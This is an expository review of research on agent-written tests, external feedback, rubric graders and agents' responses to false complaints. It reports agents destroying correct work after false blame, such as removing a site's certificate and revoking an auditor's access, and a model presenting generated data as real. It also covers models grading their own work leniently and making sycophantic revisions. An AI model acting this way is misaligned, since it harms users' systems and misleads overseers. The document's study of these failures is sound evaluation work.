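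### Tests that agents write for themselves

An agent can run the tests that a project's developers wrote, or it can write its own. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied agent-written tests in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. They examined six models on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, using a simple agent that leaves most decisions about testing to the model.

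The models differed widely in how often they wrote tests. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the issues and wrote a test file for 83.6%. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% but wrote one for only 2.4%, and Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote one for 97.6%.

These differences don't show what the tests contributed, because the models also differ in other ways. Comparing issues within a single model can also mislead, because an agent may test more when it is struggling. When agents wrote test files, they ran them an average of 6.45 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.82 times on issues they solved.

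Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions for four of the models to encourage or discourage writing new test files. The models started or stopped writing them as requested on 36.8% to 93.2% of issues. The number of issues each model solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no change was significant. The amount of computation changed substantially for three of the four models.

This experiment concerns only the writing of test files. An agent that writes none can still run the project's existing tests or try out code in a short command. GPT-5.2 evidently does some of this, since Lin and colleagues counted an average of 2.0 test runs per issue when it used the same simple agent.

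The files from the five models that wrote enough of them to analyse contained more statements that printed a value than assertions, which check that a condition holds. Printed values can help an agent understand a program, but the agent has to judge for itself whether they are right.

Cuadron and Gupta measured how well agents' tests distinguish right code from wrong. They had four models write test suites from only a task's description, then ran the suites on implementations known to be right or wrong. Only 30% to 56% of the suites passed a correct implementation written by a developer. The suites rejected 13% to 84% of the wrong implementations, depending on the model, although that range is based on only 7 to 20 projects per model. An agent that relies on such tests can therefore reject correct code or accept wrong code.

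Extra reasoning may sometimes be a better use of money than extra testing. In one experiment, agents built the same web application 90 times from the same specification. Giving them a browser-based testing tool raised the cost by 42% to 68% without making the application work better. Raising the reasoning effort from high to the next level increased the share of runs that were perfect on the first try from 28% to 89%, and cost 9% to 29% more. But many of the failures on the first try were in packaging the application for deployment, and the comparison could easily come out differently for another kind of program.

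### Tests and verdicts from outside the agent

Tests written by people who know what the software should do ought to be more useful. In Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment, agents had to complete 20 consecutive requests on the same project. Each request began a new conversation, and the agent had to build on the code from earlier requests. Hidden tests checked the work on every request, but the agent never saw the results.

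Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run were only slightly more likely to be right. About 8.3% of them failed the hidden tests for that request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Since 59% of the failures followed a passing run, the failure rate for submissions without a passing run was roughly 9%. The agents used models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, that are much newer than those in Lin and colleagues' experiment, so the weakness of agents' own tests isn't limited to older models.

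In a separate comparison, Cuadron and Gupta let the agent read and run the developers' tests for earlier requests, but hid the tests for the next request. The visible tests served as *regression tests*, which check that existing features still work. They raised the success rate on the next request by 4 to 5 points for both models with usable data, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The gain was about the same whether the existing code came from the agent or from the developers.

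Part of this gain came from reading the test files, which, as Cuadron and Gupta note, revealed function names and conventions that the next request relied on. Lin and colleagues' agents could still read a project's existing tests when they weren't allowed to run them. Their experiment therefore measures the value of running tests, while this one combines it with the value of reading them.

Cuadron and Gupta also tested much more limited outside information. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. Across ten models, the average share of 20-request sequences that ended with every hidden test passing rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points. These gains combine the effect of knowing that verification failed with the effect of another round of work. The repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 points, the share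 of sequences in which an agent broke a test that had previously passed.

More specific feedback worked better. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as repeating the bare message for roughly three rounds.

Learning whether code is correct may help more in a sequence of requests than on a single bug, because later work builds on that code. In one version of the experiment, three models attempted the next request starting from either their own undetected mistake or the developers' correct code. They failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when starting from the mistake, although the difference for one model could be due to chance. Lin and colleagues' results don't capture this benefit, because SWE-bench scores each issue separately.

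### Defects that nobody has reported

In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents have no bug report or other sign that something is wrong. They collected 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the developers' first change passed its tests but introduced a defect, which the second change repaired. The median gap between the two changes was 88 days.

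The agents received a description of only the first change. The researchers then ran two sets of tests, one for the requested change and one for the defect the developers had discovered later. Across 11 models, agents completed the requested change in 60.7% of cases. They both completed it and avoided the defect in only 14.8% of cases, or about a quarter of the changes they completed.

All 11 models failed a task that involved changing the order of some steps in a Python library. The new order made the library read the output of a *generator* twice, but a generator can supply its values only once. The developers eventually fixed this with a single line that stored the values first.

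The agents usually had the skill to fix such defects. Five of the models repaired the defect in 91.2% of cases on average when Patel and colleagues described it to them. The same five had completed the original change and avoided the defect in 19.9% of cases. The repair started from the developers' code rather than the agent's own, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain much of it.

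These percentages are weak evidence of how often agents introduce bugs in ordinary work. The benchmark is unusually hard by design, since every case comes from a change in which human developers and reviewers also missed the defect.

Patel and colleagues then tried two ways to make agents more careful without telling them what was wrong. They either added a request to consider edge cases to the original prompt, or had the agent review its finished patch and repair any problems it found. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of requested changes completed, followed by the percentage completed without the defect.

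| Model | Original prompt | Request to consider edge cases | Review of the finished patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 / 18.4 | 82.5 / 31.6 | 69.8 / 24.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8 / 24.5 | 75.5 / 32.5 | 68.4 / 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9 / 17.0 | 44.8 / 13.7 | 57.1 / 18.4 |

With review, all three models produced more patches that avoided the defect but fewer that did what the user had asked. Reviewing every answer had a similar drawback in Huang and colleagues' experiments on reasoning problems. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol to think about edge cases from the start worked much better than asking it to review the patch afterwards, but reviewing afterwards worked better for Claude Sonnet 5.

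Models may also be particularly lenient towards their own code. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished implementations without knowing who wrote them. The models could write and run tests, but their verdicts were right only 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of wrong implementations by other models. The remaining models showed a smaller difference or none, and most of them accepted nearly everything. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that models gain least from verifying their own answers.

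### What running code does to the written reasoning

Running code can also change how a model explains its answer. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025), a paper accepted for the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026, compared seven models with and without the ability to run Python. It used 1,000 competition mathematics problems on which code is useful but not enough to produce a full solution. According to a summary by Megagon Labs, an AI research company, access to tools raised accuracy by up to 19.3 points but weakened the models' reasoning.

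They were concerned that a model might test many cases by computer, notice a pattern and give the right answer without showing why the pattern must hold. To check for this, they took problems with correct final answers and gave GPT-5 two of the model's solutions to each, one written with Python and one without. GPT-5 then chose the solution with fewer errors in its reasoning.

| Model | Correct without Python (%) | Correct with Python (%) | Judge preferred the solution with Python (%) |
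| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 |

o4-mini had the 19.3-point gain. The paper's other headline figure is that models without tools win these comparisons up to 41.5% more often. This matches the result for GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell slightly when it had Python. The judge preferred the solutions with Python only for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained most in accuracy. No model had both a large gain in accuracy and weaker reasoning by this measure.

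Another measure fits the paper's account better. With Python, the share of reference-solution steps that the models left out rose by 0.7 to 5.0 percentage points across all seven models. Some of the increase could come from harder problems rather than from the reasoning, because a model that answers more problems correctly probably solves harder ones too. A solution can also be valid without following the reference.

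Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that the judge was more likely to prefer the solution without Python when the model had run code many times for the other one. They take this as evidence that heavier use of the tool weakens reasoning, but harder tasks may lead models both to run more code and to explain themselves less well. The researchers also read some of the solutions that the automatic measures had flagged and found the problem in 54.3% of them. Because these solutions had already been flagged, the figure doesn't estimate how common the problem is overall.

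The loss seems avoidable even when the model uses code. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to treat results from code only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred these solutions to the ordinary ones with Python 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. When they instead trained the model on pairs of solutions to prefer the one with fuller reasoning, the judge preferred its solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy was 27.6%.

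## Written comments from a grader that knows the criteria

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models revise essays and other long answers, using lists of criteria in place of tests. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 domains and include California bar exam questions, essay questions from South Korean universities, and hard problems in mathematics and science. Each problem has a checklist averaging 9.9 yes-or-no questions about what a good answer contains. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every item.

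The researchers tested 34 models, allowing each up to five answers per problem. In one condition, the prompt asked the model to keep refining its answer, or to stop if there was nothing left to improve. In the other, the prompt also listed the criteria the last answer had failed, reworded as instructions.

| Model (% of answers meeting every item) | First answer | Fifth turn, no guidance | Fifth turn, given the unmet items |
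| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |

Without guidance, scores changed by between −2.5 and 2.6 points, in line with the results for intrinsic self-correction on reasoning problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, but the share of items it met fell from 72.5% to 71.4%. Law was a partial exception, with gains of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini.

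Most of the larger models improved greatly when the prompt included the unmet items. Lee and colleagues didn't test fresh attempts, which might have done better than unguided revision. But for four of these six models, fresh attempts would have to close a gap of more than 60 points, which seems very unlikely.

GPT-5 did worse with guidance than several models that had lower first scores. One possible cause is the limit of 10,000 tokens per response, which could cut off models that reason at length. With guidance, the version of Qwen3-30B that answers directly reached 89.5% and the version that reasons first reached 77.5%, which fits this explanation.

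### Finding the fault or fixing it

Unguided revision could fail because a model doesn't find what is wrong or because it can't fix it. To test which, Lee and colleagues limited the feedback to half of each checklist. The models dealt well with the items in that half but still struggled with the rest. Lee and colleagues conclude that some models can revise well but don't identify what needs revising.

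In another experiment, two models received the full checklist but not the grader's verdicts, so they had to identify which items they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% this way, compared with 31.3% without guidance and 94.7% with the list of unmet items. Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2%, compared with 4.6% without guidance and 69.7% with the list. For both models, the checklist alone produced about two thirds of the improvement seen with the list of unmet items, and the rest came from being told which items the answer had failed.

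A model may fail to find the fault in its answer because it overlooks a mistake in its own reasoning, or because it has no way of knowing that the grader expects a particular point. For example, a bar exam answer can be sensible throughout and still lose marks for an issue it never raised. The large benefit of seeing the criteria suggests that much of the difficulty came from not knowing what the grader expected, although a criterion can also help a model notice a mistake.

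*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found a smaller gap when it compared revisions made with and without written feedback and checked whether each had resolved the issue. On naturalistic data, a large model resolved 89% of issues with feedback and 70% without it, and a small model 53% and 26%. When the researchers had deliberately corrupted the response, the large model resolved 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it. Resolving one issue is much easier than satisfying ten checklist items at once, so these results are compatible with the very low unguided scores on RefineBench.

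### How much of the answer a checklist item gives away

For most of the problems, Lee and colleagues had language models write the checklist from a reference answer, then edited it by hand. Experts judged 96.1% of a sample of checklist items appropriate for grading, but such items can still reveal a lot when used as feedback.

One biology question lists eight combinations, each matching a type of mimicry or signalling with two species and their traits, and asks which three are correct. The right answer is 1, 4 and 8, and one of the checklist items includes those numbers, so a model that fails this item receives the answer in its feedback.

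Other items reveal less. For a chemistry problem about an unknown compound, the checklist specifies which measurements to use and what to infer from some of them, but doesn't name the compound. For a statistics problem, one item requires a specific counterexample to every false statement but doesn't supply any, although another item mentions an auxiliary quantity from the reference proof.

Lee and colleagues don't report how many items contain the answer or a key step, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from copying. The full-guidance condition also has nothing like hidden tests, because the same items serve as feedback and as the scoring standard. In the half-checklist condition, the withheld items work like hidden tests, and the models did badly on them.

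The grader, GPT-4.1, also adds some uncertainty. Its verdicts matched those of human experts on 90% of the items the experts checked. An answer has to meet about ten items to pass, so one wrong verdict can change the result. If the grader wrongly failed 5% of satisfied items, independently of one another, an answer that met all ten items would pass only about 60% of the time.

### Comments with the answer masked

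Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tried to give models excellent feedback without giving away the answer. A solver model attempted a question. If it was wrong, it received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in the prompt. The feedback came in three grades:

- The lowest grade said only that the answer was wrong.
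- For the middle grade, the solver wrote comments on its own attempt after seeing the right answer, along with a worked solution if the dataset had one.
- For the highest grade, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the comments using the same information.

Software then replaced the right answer in the comments with the word "masked". It removed the letter of the right option from multiple-choice feedback and all accepted spellings of the answer from trivia feedback. For multiplying two five-digit numbers, it also removed the intermediate products, because the solver could otherwise have just added them up to get the answer.

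The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and the nine tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and arithmetic. Better feedback clearly helped. Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with GPT-4.1 mini's comments. This was 26.7 points more than when it was told only that it was wrong. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. Both conditions allowed the same number of rounds, so the difference comes from the content of the comments. (AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 26.7 points is eight of them.)

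Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. The solvers then levelled off below what Jiang and colleagues call the target accuracy, the score of an ideal solver that makes full use of all the feedback it receives. The target can be below 100% because some of the feedback is wrong or too vague to use. If a solver still misses 10% of questions after ten rounds, and 63% of those misses come from failing to use good feedback, its target is its 90% accuracy plus those 6.3 points, or about 96%. The best solvers finished 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA.

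Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the remaining errors by reading the attempts and the feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels on a sample. For the two Claude solvers, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of the errors on four tasks to "feedback resistance", meaning that the solver didn't use good feedback, and up to 31% to poor feedback. Some of these percentages are based on very few questions. The split for Claude with extended thinking on GPQA, 85.7% to 14.3%, would fit a total of seven questions.

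### What counts as resistance

"Resistance" suggests that the solver could have corrected its answer and didn't. The label doesn't establish this, because a solver that understands a comment but can't carry it out leaves much the same record. This problem can be large, as in an arithmetic task that required multiplying numbers written in base 16. The feedback left the intermediate products visible, but no solver got above 20% after ten rounds. The targets for this task were lower because the feedback was often flawed, but the solvers fell short of those as well.

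One of the paper's examples of resistance is doubtful for another reason. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout answered wheat, citing Norman Borlaug's work. The grader told it to look for the crop that had really come first, but gave no fact that pointed to a different one. Llama answered wheat again. Wheat is a defensible answer, and the comment gave Llama little information except that its answer didn't match the answer key.

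Multiple-choice questions provide better evidence that solvers get stuck even when the correction is easy. A GPQA question has four options, so a solver could get it right within four answers by elimination alone. But the models often repeated the same one or two options. When asked, they nearly always replied that they understood the feedback and were willing to change their answer.

Anchoring may explain part of this, because the prompt contained every earlier wrong answer and most of the solvers ran with randomness switched off. Gradually increasing the randomness barely helped. Drawing 25 answers per round and discarding those already known to be wrong helped more, but it uses far more attempts, and the scores still fell short of the targets. The study had no condition in which the solver started afresh.

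Jiang and colleagues looked for other causes and found little support for three of them:

- *Complex reasoning.* Llama 4 Scout improved more with feedback on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication. This is a narrow test, since it initially solved only 0.9% and 2.2% of these problems.
- *Familiar subjects.* On trivia questions, the popularity of the relevant Wikipedia pages had no consistent relationship with how much Llama 3.3 improved.
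- *Questions that are hard for every model.* Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models never solved, only two defeated all three. The overlap was larger on AIME, at 5 of 14.

Jiang and colleagues' results on confidence depend on how they measured it. In an earlier analysis, the average probability that a model gave to the words of its first answer didn't predict how much it would improve. The published version instead used semantic entropy, which is low when repeated samples all give answers with the same meaning. By that measure, models were harder to correct on questions where they were more confident. This makes sense if an uncertain model already produces the right answer some of the time and needs only a little help to settle on it.

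### Why the two studies differ

RefineBench reports near-perfect revision, while *Feedback Friction* reports that models resist correction. These conclusions seem opposed, and differences in model quality don't fully explain why. Llama 4 Maverick, which was in both studies, reached 96.5% on GPQA but only 59.2% on RefineBench with full guidance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 93.3% on RefineBench, but neither version of it reached its target on AIME.

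Much of the difference probably comes from how much work the feedback leaves for the model. A checklist item often states what the answer should contain, and a model can satisfy it by adding a paragraph on it. A masked comment on a competition problem may point out which step is wrong, but the model still has to do the mathematics. RefineBench therefore mostly shows that capable models can follow specific instructions about content, while *Feedback Friction* shows that a model can't always fix a mistake even when it knows where the mistake is.

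Masking can't explain every failure, however. In an example from *Seq@K* (2026), a study of repeated revision, the model had the information it needed, because the feedback pointed out that it had answered an off-topic question instead of declining it. Its revisions still answered the question and changed only the suggested side job, from painting at live events to pet portraits and then to painting commissions. The study also found that a revision could address every point in the feedback and still fail because it no longer met a criterion that an earlier response had met.

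Something similar may have happened on RefineBench. Llama 3.1 70B met 83.4% of checklist items after its first guided revision, then 81.7%, 87.7% and 85.2% after the next three. The share fell twice even though the model received a list of its unmet items before each revision.

*In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes the same kinds of failure and suggests two causes: wrong text accumulates in the conversation, and the feedback arrives as a separate instruction that the model has to match to the right place. The second explanation fits Li and colleagues' experiment with Lean, where error messages worked better when inserted at the line where the error occurred.

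### Seven models grading one another's projects

In a longer project, a grader has more to comment on and the writer can check more without help. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) adapted an assignment for third-year statistics students. A writer model chose a question, downloaded real data, wrote the code to clean and analyse it, and produced a short paper. Software ran the project from scratch and recorded any errors. A grader model then read the files and this execution report, and marked the project on a 26-item rubric.

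The writer received the report and the grader's marks and comments, revised the project, and later did so again. Seven models from five developers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, served as both writers and graders. The developers' most expensive models cost too much to include. Alexander ran each of the 49 pairings three times, for 147 runs.

The average score rose from 59% to 76%, and most of the rise came after the first revision. About a third of the rise came from fewer projects scoring zero, which the rubric gives for certain violations, such as using simulated data in the paper. Without the projects that scored zero, the average rose from 70% to 80%.

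Each revision also gave the writer another 30 minutes and 40 tool calls. Alexander therefore had the writers revise their first submissions with the same extra time and tool calls but no report, marks or comments. In another condition, the writers had the time and tool calls of all three rounds in one session and submitted once. The table shows the average marks given by the six models other than the writer.

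| Writer (average score, %) | First submission | Two revisions, no feedback | Two revisions, with feedback | One long session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93 | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90 | 92 | 93 | 90 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77 | 78 | 87 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63 | 81 | 86 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62 | 70 | 71 | 50 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14 | 31 | 36 | 33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 8 | 45 | 0 |

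Excluding Haiku, the writers' average score rose from about 66% to 74% without feedback and to 78% with it, so roughly two thirds of the improvement with feedback came from the chance to keep working. The long session without feedback brought four of the seven writers within three points of their score with feedback, but it worked poorly for Gemini and Haiku, which used only about half of their tool calls. These results are less precise because each writer had only three long sessions.

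Haiku is the exception because it kept breaking a rule without detecting the violation. Fifteen of its 21 first submissions scored zero for presenting generated data as real. Working longer didn't fix this, but the graders' comments often did. GPT-6 Luna also clearly benefited from feedback, and it accounts for about 40% of the advantage that writers other than Haiku gained over revising without feedback.

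The writers had the full rubric from the beginning, which helps explain why feedback added so much less here than on RefineBench. The two RefineBench models that received the checklist without verdicts also knew the criteria, and that alone gave them most of the benefit. Alexander's writers could also run their own code, so they could find many of the errors listed in the execution report themselves.

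The writers usually acted on the comments, changing a related file 76% of the time when an item had lost marks. The item's mark then rose in 47% of cases and fell in 6%. But 26 of the 294 revisions made with feedback broke a project that had been running. In 24 of those 26, the writer ran out of time or tool calls before ending the session. By the final round, about 79% of projects with feedback ran, compared with 80% of those without it.

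### Noise and leniency in the marks

When the same grader marked the same final submission three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average. About half of the score changes between rounds (45% in the second round and 51% in the third) were smaller than this variation. An average over many runs is more reliable, but a gain of a few points by one project in one round is very weak evidence of improvement.

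The choice of grader made a much bigger difference. For a typical writer's first submissions, the most lenient grader's average was 28 points above the harshest grader's. All the graders except Haiku largely agreed on which projects were better, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between their marks. Alexander also had the models mark 56 real student projects out of 100, without an execution report. On average, GPT-6 Sol's marks were 48 points below the teaching assistants', and Gemini's were 10 points below.

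An erratic grader can also make work seem to improve more than it did. Scores on projects graded by Haiku rose by 32 points, the largest increase for any grader. Haiku had given zero to seven of the 21 first submissions it graded, and for four of those seven, no other model gave a zero. Much of the increase came from Haiku giving more normal marks later. This is a good reason to have other graders mark the final work, as Alexander did.

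On average, models gave their own final submissions about 9 points more than the other six graders did. The gap was 37 points for Haiku and 23 for Gemini, while Opus and both GPT models marked themselves slightly lower than the others did. Haiku's and Gemini's gaps partly reflect general leniency, since both gave high marks to most writers. But leniency that adds the same amount to every mark can't explain the 9-point average, because it widens the lenient model's own gap and narrows the other six by the same total.

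Haiku's own gap seems to come partly from its failure to detect secretly generated data, the fault that had ruined its own submissions. When all seven models marked Haiku's first submissions, Haiku gave them 54% on average and Opus gave them 2%. Alexander also planted faults, one at a time, in a good project. When the fault was secretly generated data, six graders gave the project zero and Haiku gave it 100%.

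The other planted faults barely changed the marks. The original project averaged 95%, and versions with a false main finding or with tests that checked nothing each averaged 92%. This doesn't prove that the graders missed the faults, because tests are worth only 4 of the rubric's 108 points. But a writer trying to raise its mark has little incentive to fix a false finding that lowers the mark by only 3 percentage points.

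### Weak graders and strong writers

A better grader seemed to help a weak writer. When Opus had graded Haiku's projects during the rounds, the other graders gave the final versions 45%, compared with 36% when Haiku had graded its own. The grader made less difference for strong writers. GPT-6 Sol's final projects received 95% when Opus had been its grader and 91% when Haiku had. Opus's final projects received 95% with either GPT-6 Sol or the weaker GPT-6 Luna as its grader.

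Alexander concludes that weaker models generally don't improve stronger ones. That is plausible, but each of these averages covers only three runs, and the strong writers had little room to improve. GPT-6 Sol's first submissions averaged 90%, so the 91% it reached with Haiku as grader isn't evidence of harm either.

A weak grader can fail to help because it is too generous. Gemini gave full marks to 51% of the submissions it graded, which left the writer with nothing to fix. Even a trivial comment can lead to a lower score. In one run, Haiku gave a project by Gemini 99% and made a single comment, about the discussion section. Gemini rewrote that section with a short script that also corrupted two formatting commands. It used up its remaining tool calls trying to repair them and never rendered the paper again, and the project's score fell to 89%.

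## Correct work reported as faulty

Most of the feedback in the experiments so far identified a real fault, so a model could do well and appear responsive to feedback by editing whenever the prompt contained a complaint. Experimenters have to include some false complaints to find out whether a model weighs complaints against the evidence.

A fair score also needs some complaints that are true. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, uses the term *false reversal* for a case in which mistaken criticism leads an agent to break something that worked. If $b$ is the share of correct work that an agent breaks after false complaints, and $f$ is the share of real faults that it fixes after true ones, its balanced accuracy is

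$$\frac{(1-b)+f}{2}$$

An agent scores 0.5 whether it ignores every complaint, breaking nothing and fixing nothing, or gives in to every complaint, breaking all the correct work and fixing all the faults.

### Agents blamed for problems they did not cause

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAVE-Bench, a benchmark in which every report of faulty work is false. Its 365 tasks cover coding, web services, social media, file management, server operations and financial transactions. In 172 tasks, the agent inherits correct work along with a record of the reasons for it. In the other 193, the agent does the work itself, and a run counts only if the result is correct. A message or a document in the workspace then wrongly attributes a problem to this work.

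Mao and colleagues built each of their tasks so that the agent has good reason to keep the existing work but can't use a local check to refute a claim that it is faulty. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. In one task, an infrastructure lead blames a website's approved certificate for a mismatch. The workspace contains the ticket that approved the certificate, but only the provider's dashboard could settle the question, and the agent can't access it. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that no replacement was available but removed the certificate anyway, which took the site's secure connections offline.

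Each run gets three separate scores:

- *Acceptance of blame.* A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the full record of the run and decides whether the agent accepted responsibility fully, partly or not at all.
- *Use of evidence.* The same judge gives full credit only if the agent cited evidence for its decision before changing anything.
- *Damage.* Software runs a fixed set of later events on whatever the agent left behind and counts the share that fail. In a billing task, for example, it splits 17 sums that don't divide evenly and checks that the parts add up to the total. An agent that breaks only the five weighted splits gets a damage score of 5/17.

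An agent can therefore apologise without changing anything, or do damage without accepting blame. The table shows 7 of the 14 models, all running in Claude Code.

| Model (% of runs) | Accepted blame at least partly | Damaged the work | Damaged it after full use of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 | 19.7 | 11.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.9 | 21.8 | 11.4 |
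| Kimi K3 | 17.0 | 23.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41.0 | 48.2 | 7.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8 | 60.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.7 | 60.0 | 1.1 |

Sonnet had the lowest damage rate of the 14 models and MiniMax-M2.7 the highest, at 60.06%. These rates count any damage, however small. In one run, Sonnet closed a ticket too early and got a damage score of 7%. When Sonnet did damage, on average about half of the later events failed, compared with 79% for MiniMax-M2.7.

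The rates also lack a baseline, because every CAVE-Bench condition raises some false doubt about the agent's work. The closest substitute is a group of tasks with no accuser, where the doubt comes only from the agent's own notes. Agents did damage in 18% of those runs, compared with 31% after a mild challenge, 42% after direct blame and 47% after repeated pressure. The groups contain different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole increase, but its size suggests that the accusation contributes to it.

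### Damage after finding the evidence

Mao and colleagues emphasise that stronger models often do damage after finding the evidence that their work was correct. This happened in 59% of the damaging runs for both Sonnet and Opus, but only 2% for Qwen3.5-9B.

Finding the evidence seems to protect the work considerably, though not completely. Sonnet got full credit for using the evidence in 93% of its runs, and it damaged the work in 8% of those runs and 73% of the rest. The damage rate with full credit was 19% for MiniMax-M2.7 and roughly 5% for Qwen3.5-9B. These rates show no clear trend with capability, so it doesn't follow that stronger models are worse at acting on evidence.

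Full credit also doesn't mean the agent had concluded its work was right. In one task, an external auditor has access to a system under a signed agreement, and a compliance officer says the official records show no authorisation. GLM-5.2 read the agreement, noted that the official records were unavailable, accepted the officer's account of them and revoked access. It got full credit because it had considered the evidence before acting. This looks more like misplaced trust in a second-hand report than an agent acting against its own conclusion.

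The judge model's labels are reasonably reliable. On 60 runs, they matched the experts' final labels 85.0% of the time for blame and 88.3% for evidence. Two experts working independently agreed with each other 90.0% and 91.7% of the time, respectively. With a sample of only 60, the judge's true match rate for blame could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 92%. The overall damage rates don't depend on the judge, because they come from the replayed events, which matched the experts' inspection in 95% of cases. Errors by the judge would mainly affect the explanation of how the damage happened.

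### Just-finished and inherited work

Nine of the models damaged work they had just built and verified more often than work they inherited, although an agent might be expected to defend its own work better. Sonnet damaged 6.4% of inherited work and 17.5% of its own fresh work, and Qwen3.8-Max damaged 7.6% and 26.9%. Four of the weaker models damaged fresh work less often, including Qwen3.5-9B, whose rate fell from 69.6% to 51.1%. Across all the models, the rate was 34.6% for inherited work and 38.5% for fresh work.

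Mao and colleagues conclude that verifying the work in the same session doesn't protect it. That seems right, but the comparison can't show that being fresh makes work more vulnerable, because the inherited and fresh tasks were different. GLM-5.2 also completed the initial work correctly on only 108 of the 193 fresh tasks, so its results for fresh work come from a selected group of tasks.

The agent program used with the model also affected the damage rate. Grok-4.5 damaged 27.3% of its work in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, while GPT-5.6-Sol's rate stayed between 47.9% and 49.9% in all four agent programs tested.

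### Requiring evidence before a change

Mao and colleagues tried three protections with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3. Without any protection, an average of 34.4% of the later events failed.

- A written rule told the agent not to undo verified work without new evidence that it could check in the workspace. This lowered the failures to 11.4%.
- A software gate blocked destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action. This lowered them to 9.6%.
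- A version of the gate that switched on only when the agent seemed to be accepting false blame or neglecting evidence lowered them to 8.9%, a reduction of 74%.

The written rule alone achieved about 90% of the best gate's reduction, so most of the benefit didn't require blocking any commands.

All three protections have an advantage on CAVE-Bench because every accusation is false and the workspace never contains the evidence that would settle it. A gate that blocked every change after the accusation would have prevented all the damage. Mao and colleagues leave true accusations to future work, so it isn't clear how many necessary repairs these protections would block.

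### When the agent can check the complaint

CAVE-Bench's results don't cover the common situation in which an agent can rerun a test. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, using 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They applied the official fix to each project and then gave the agent the old bug report. The agent had a working installation, and the project's history showed the fix as the latest change.

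Agents still edited the code in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Gloaguen and colleagues then changed the instructions for two models. They also tested 150 cases in which the code did need work because a weaker model had written an incorrect fix.

| Instructions (% of cases left unedited) | Sonnet 4.6, correct fix | GPT-5.4 mini, correct fix | Sonnet 4.6, incorrect fix | GPT-5.4 mini, incorrect fix |
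| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 | 70.7 | 77.3 |
| Reproduce the bug, then address it | 65.5 | 47.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5 | 88.5 | 81.3 | 93.6 |

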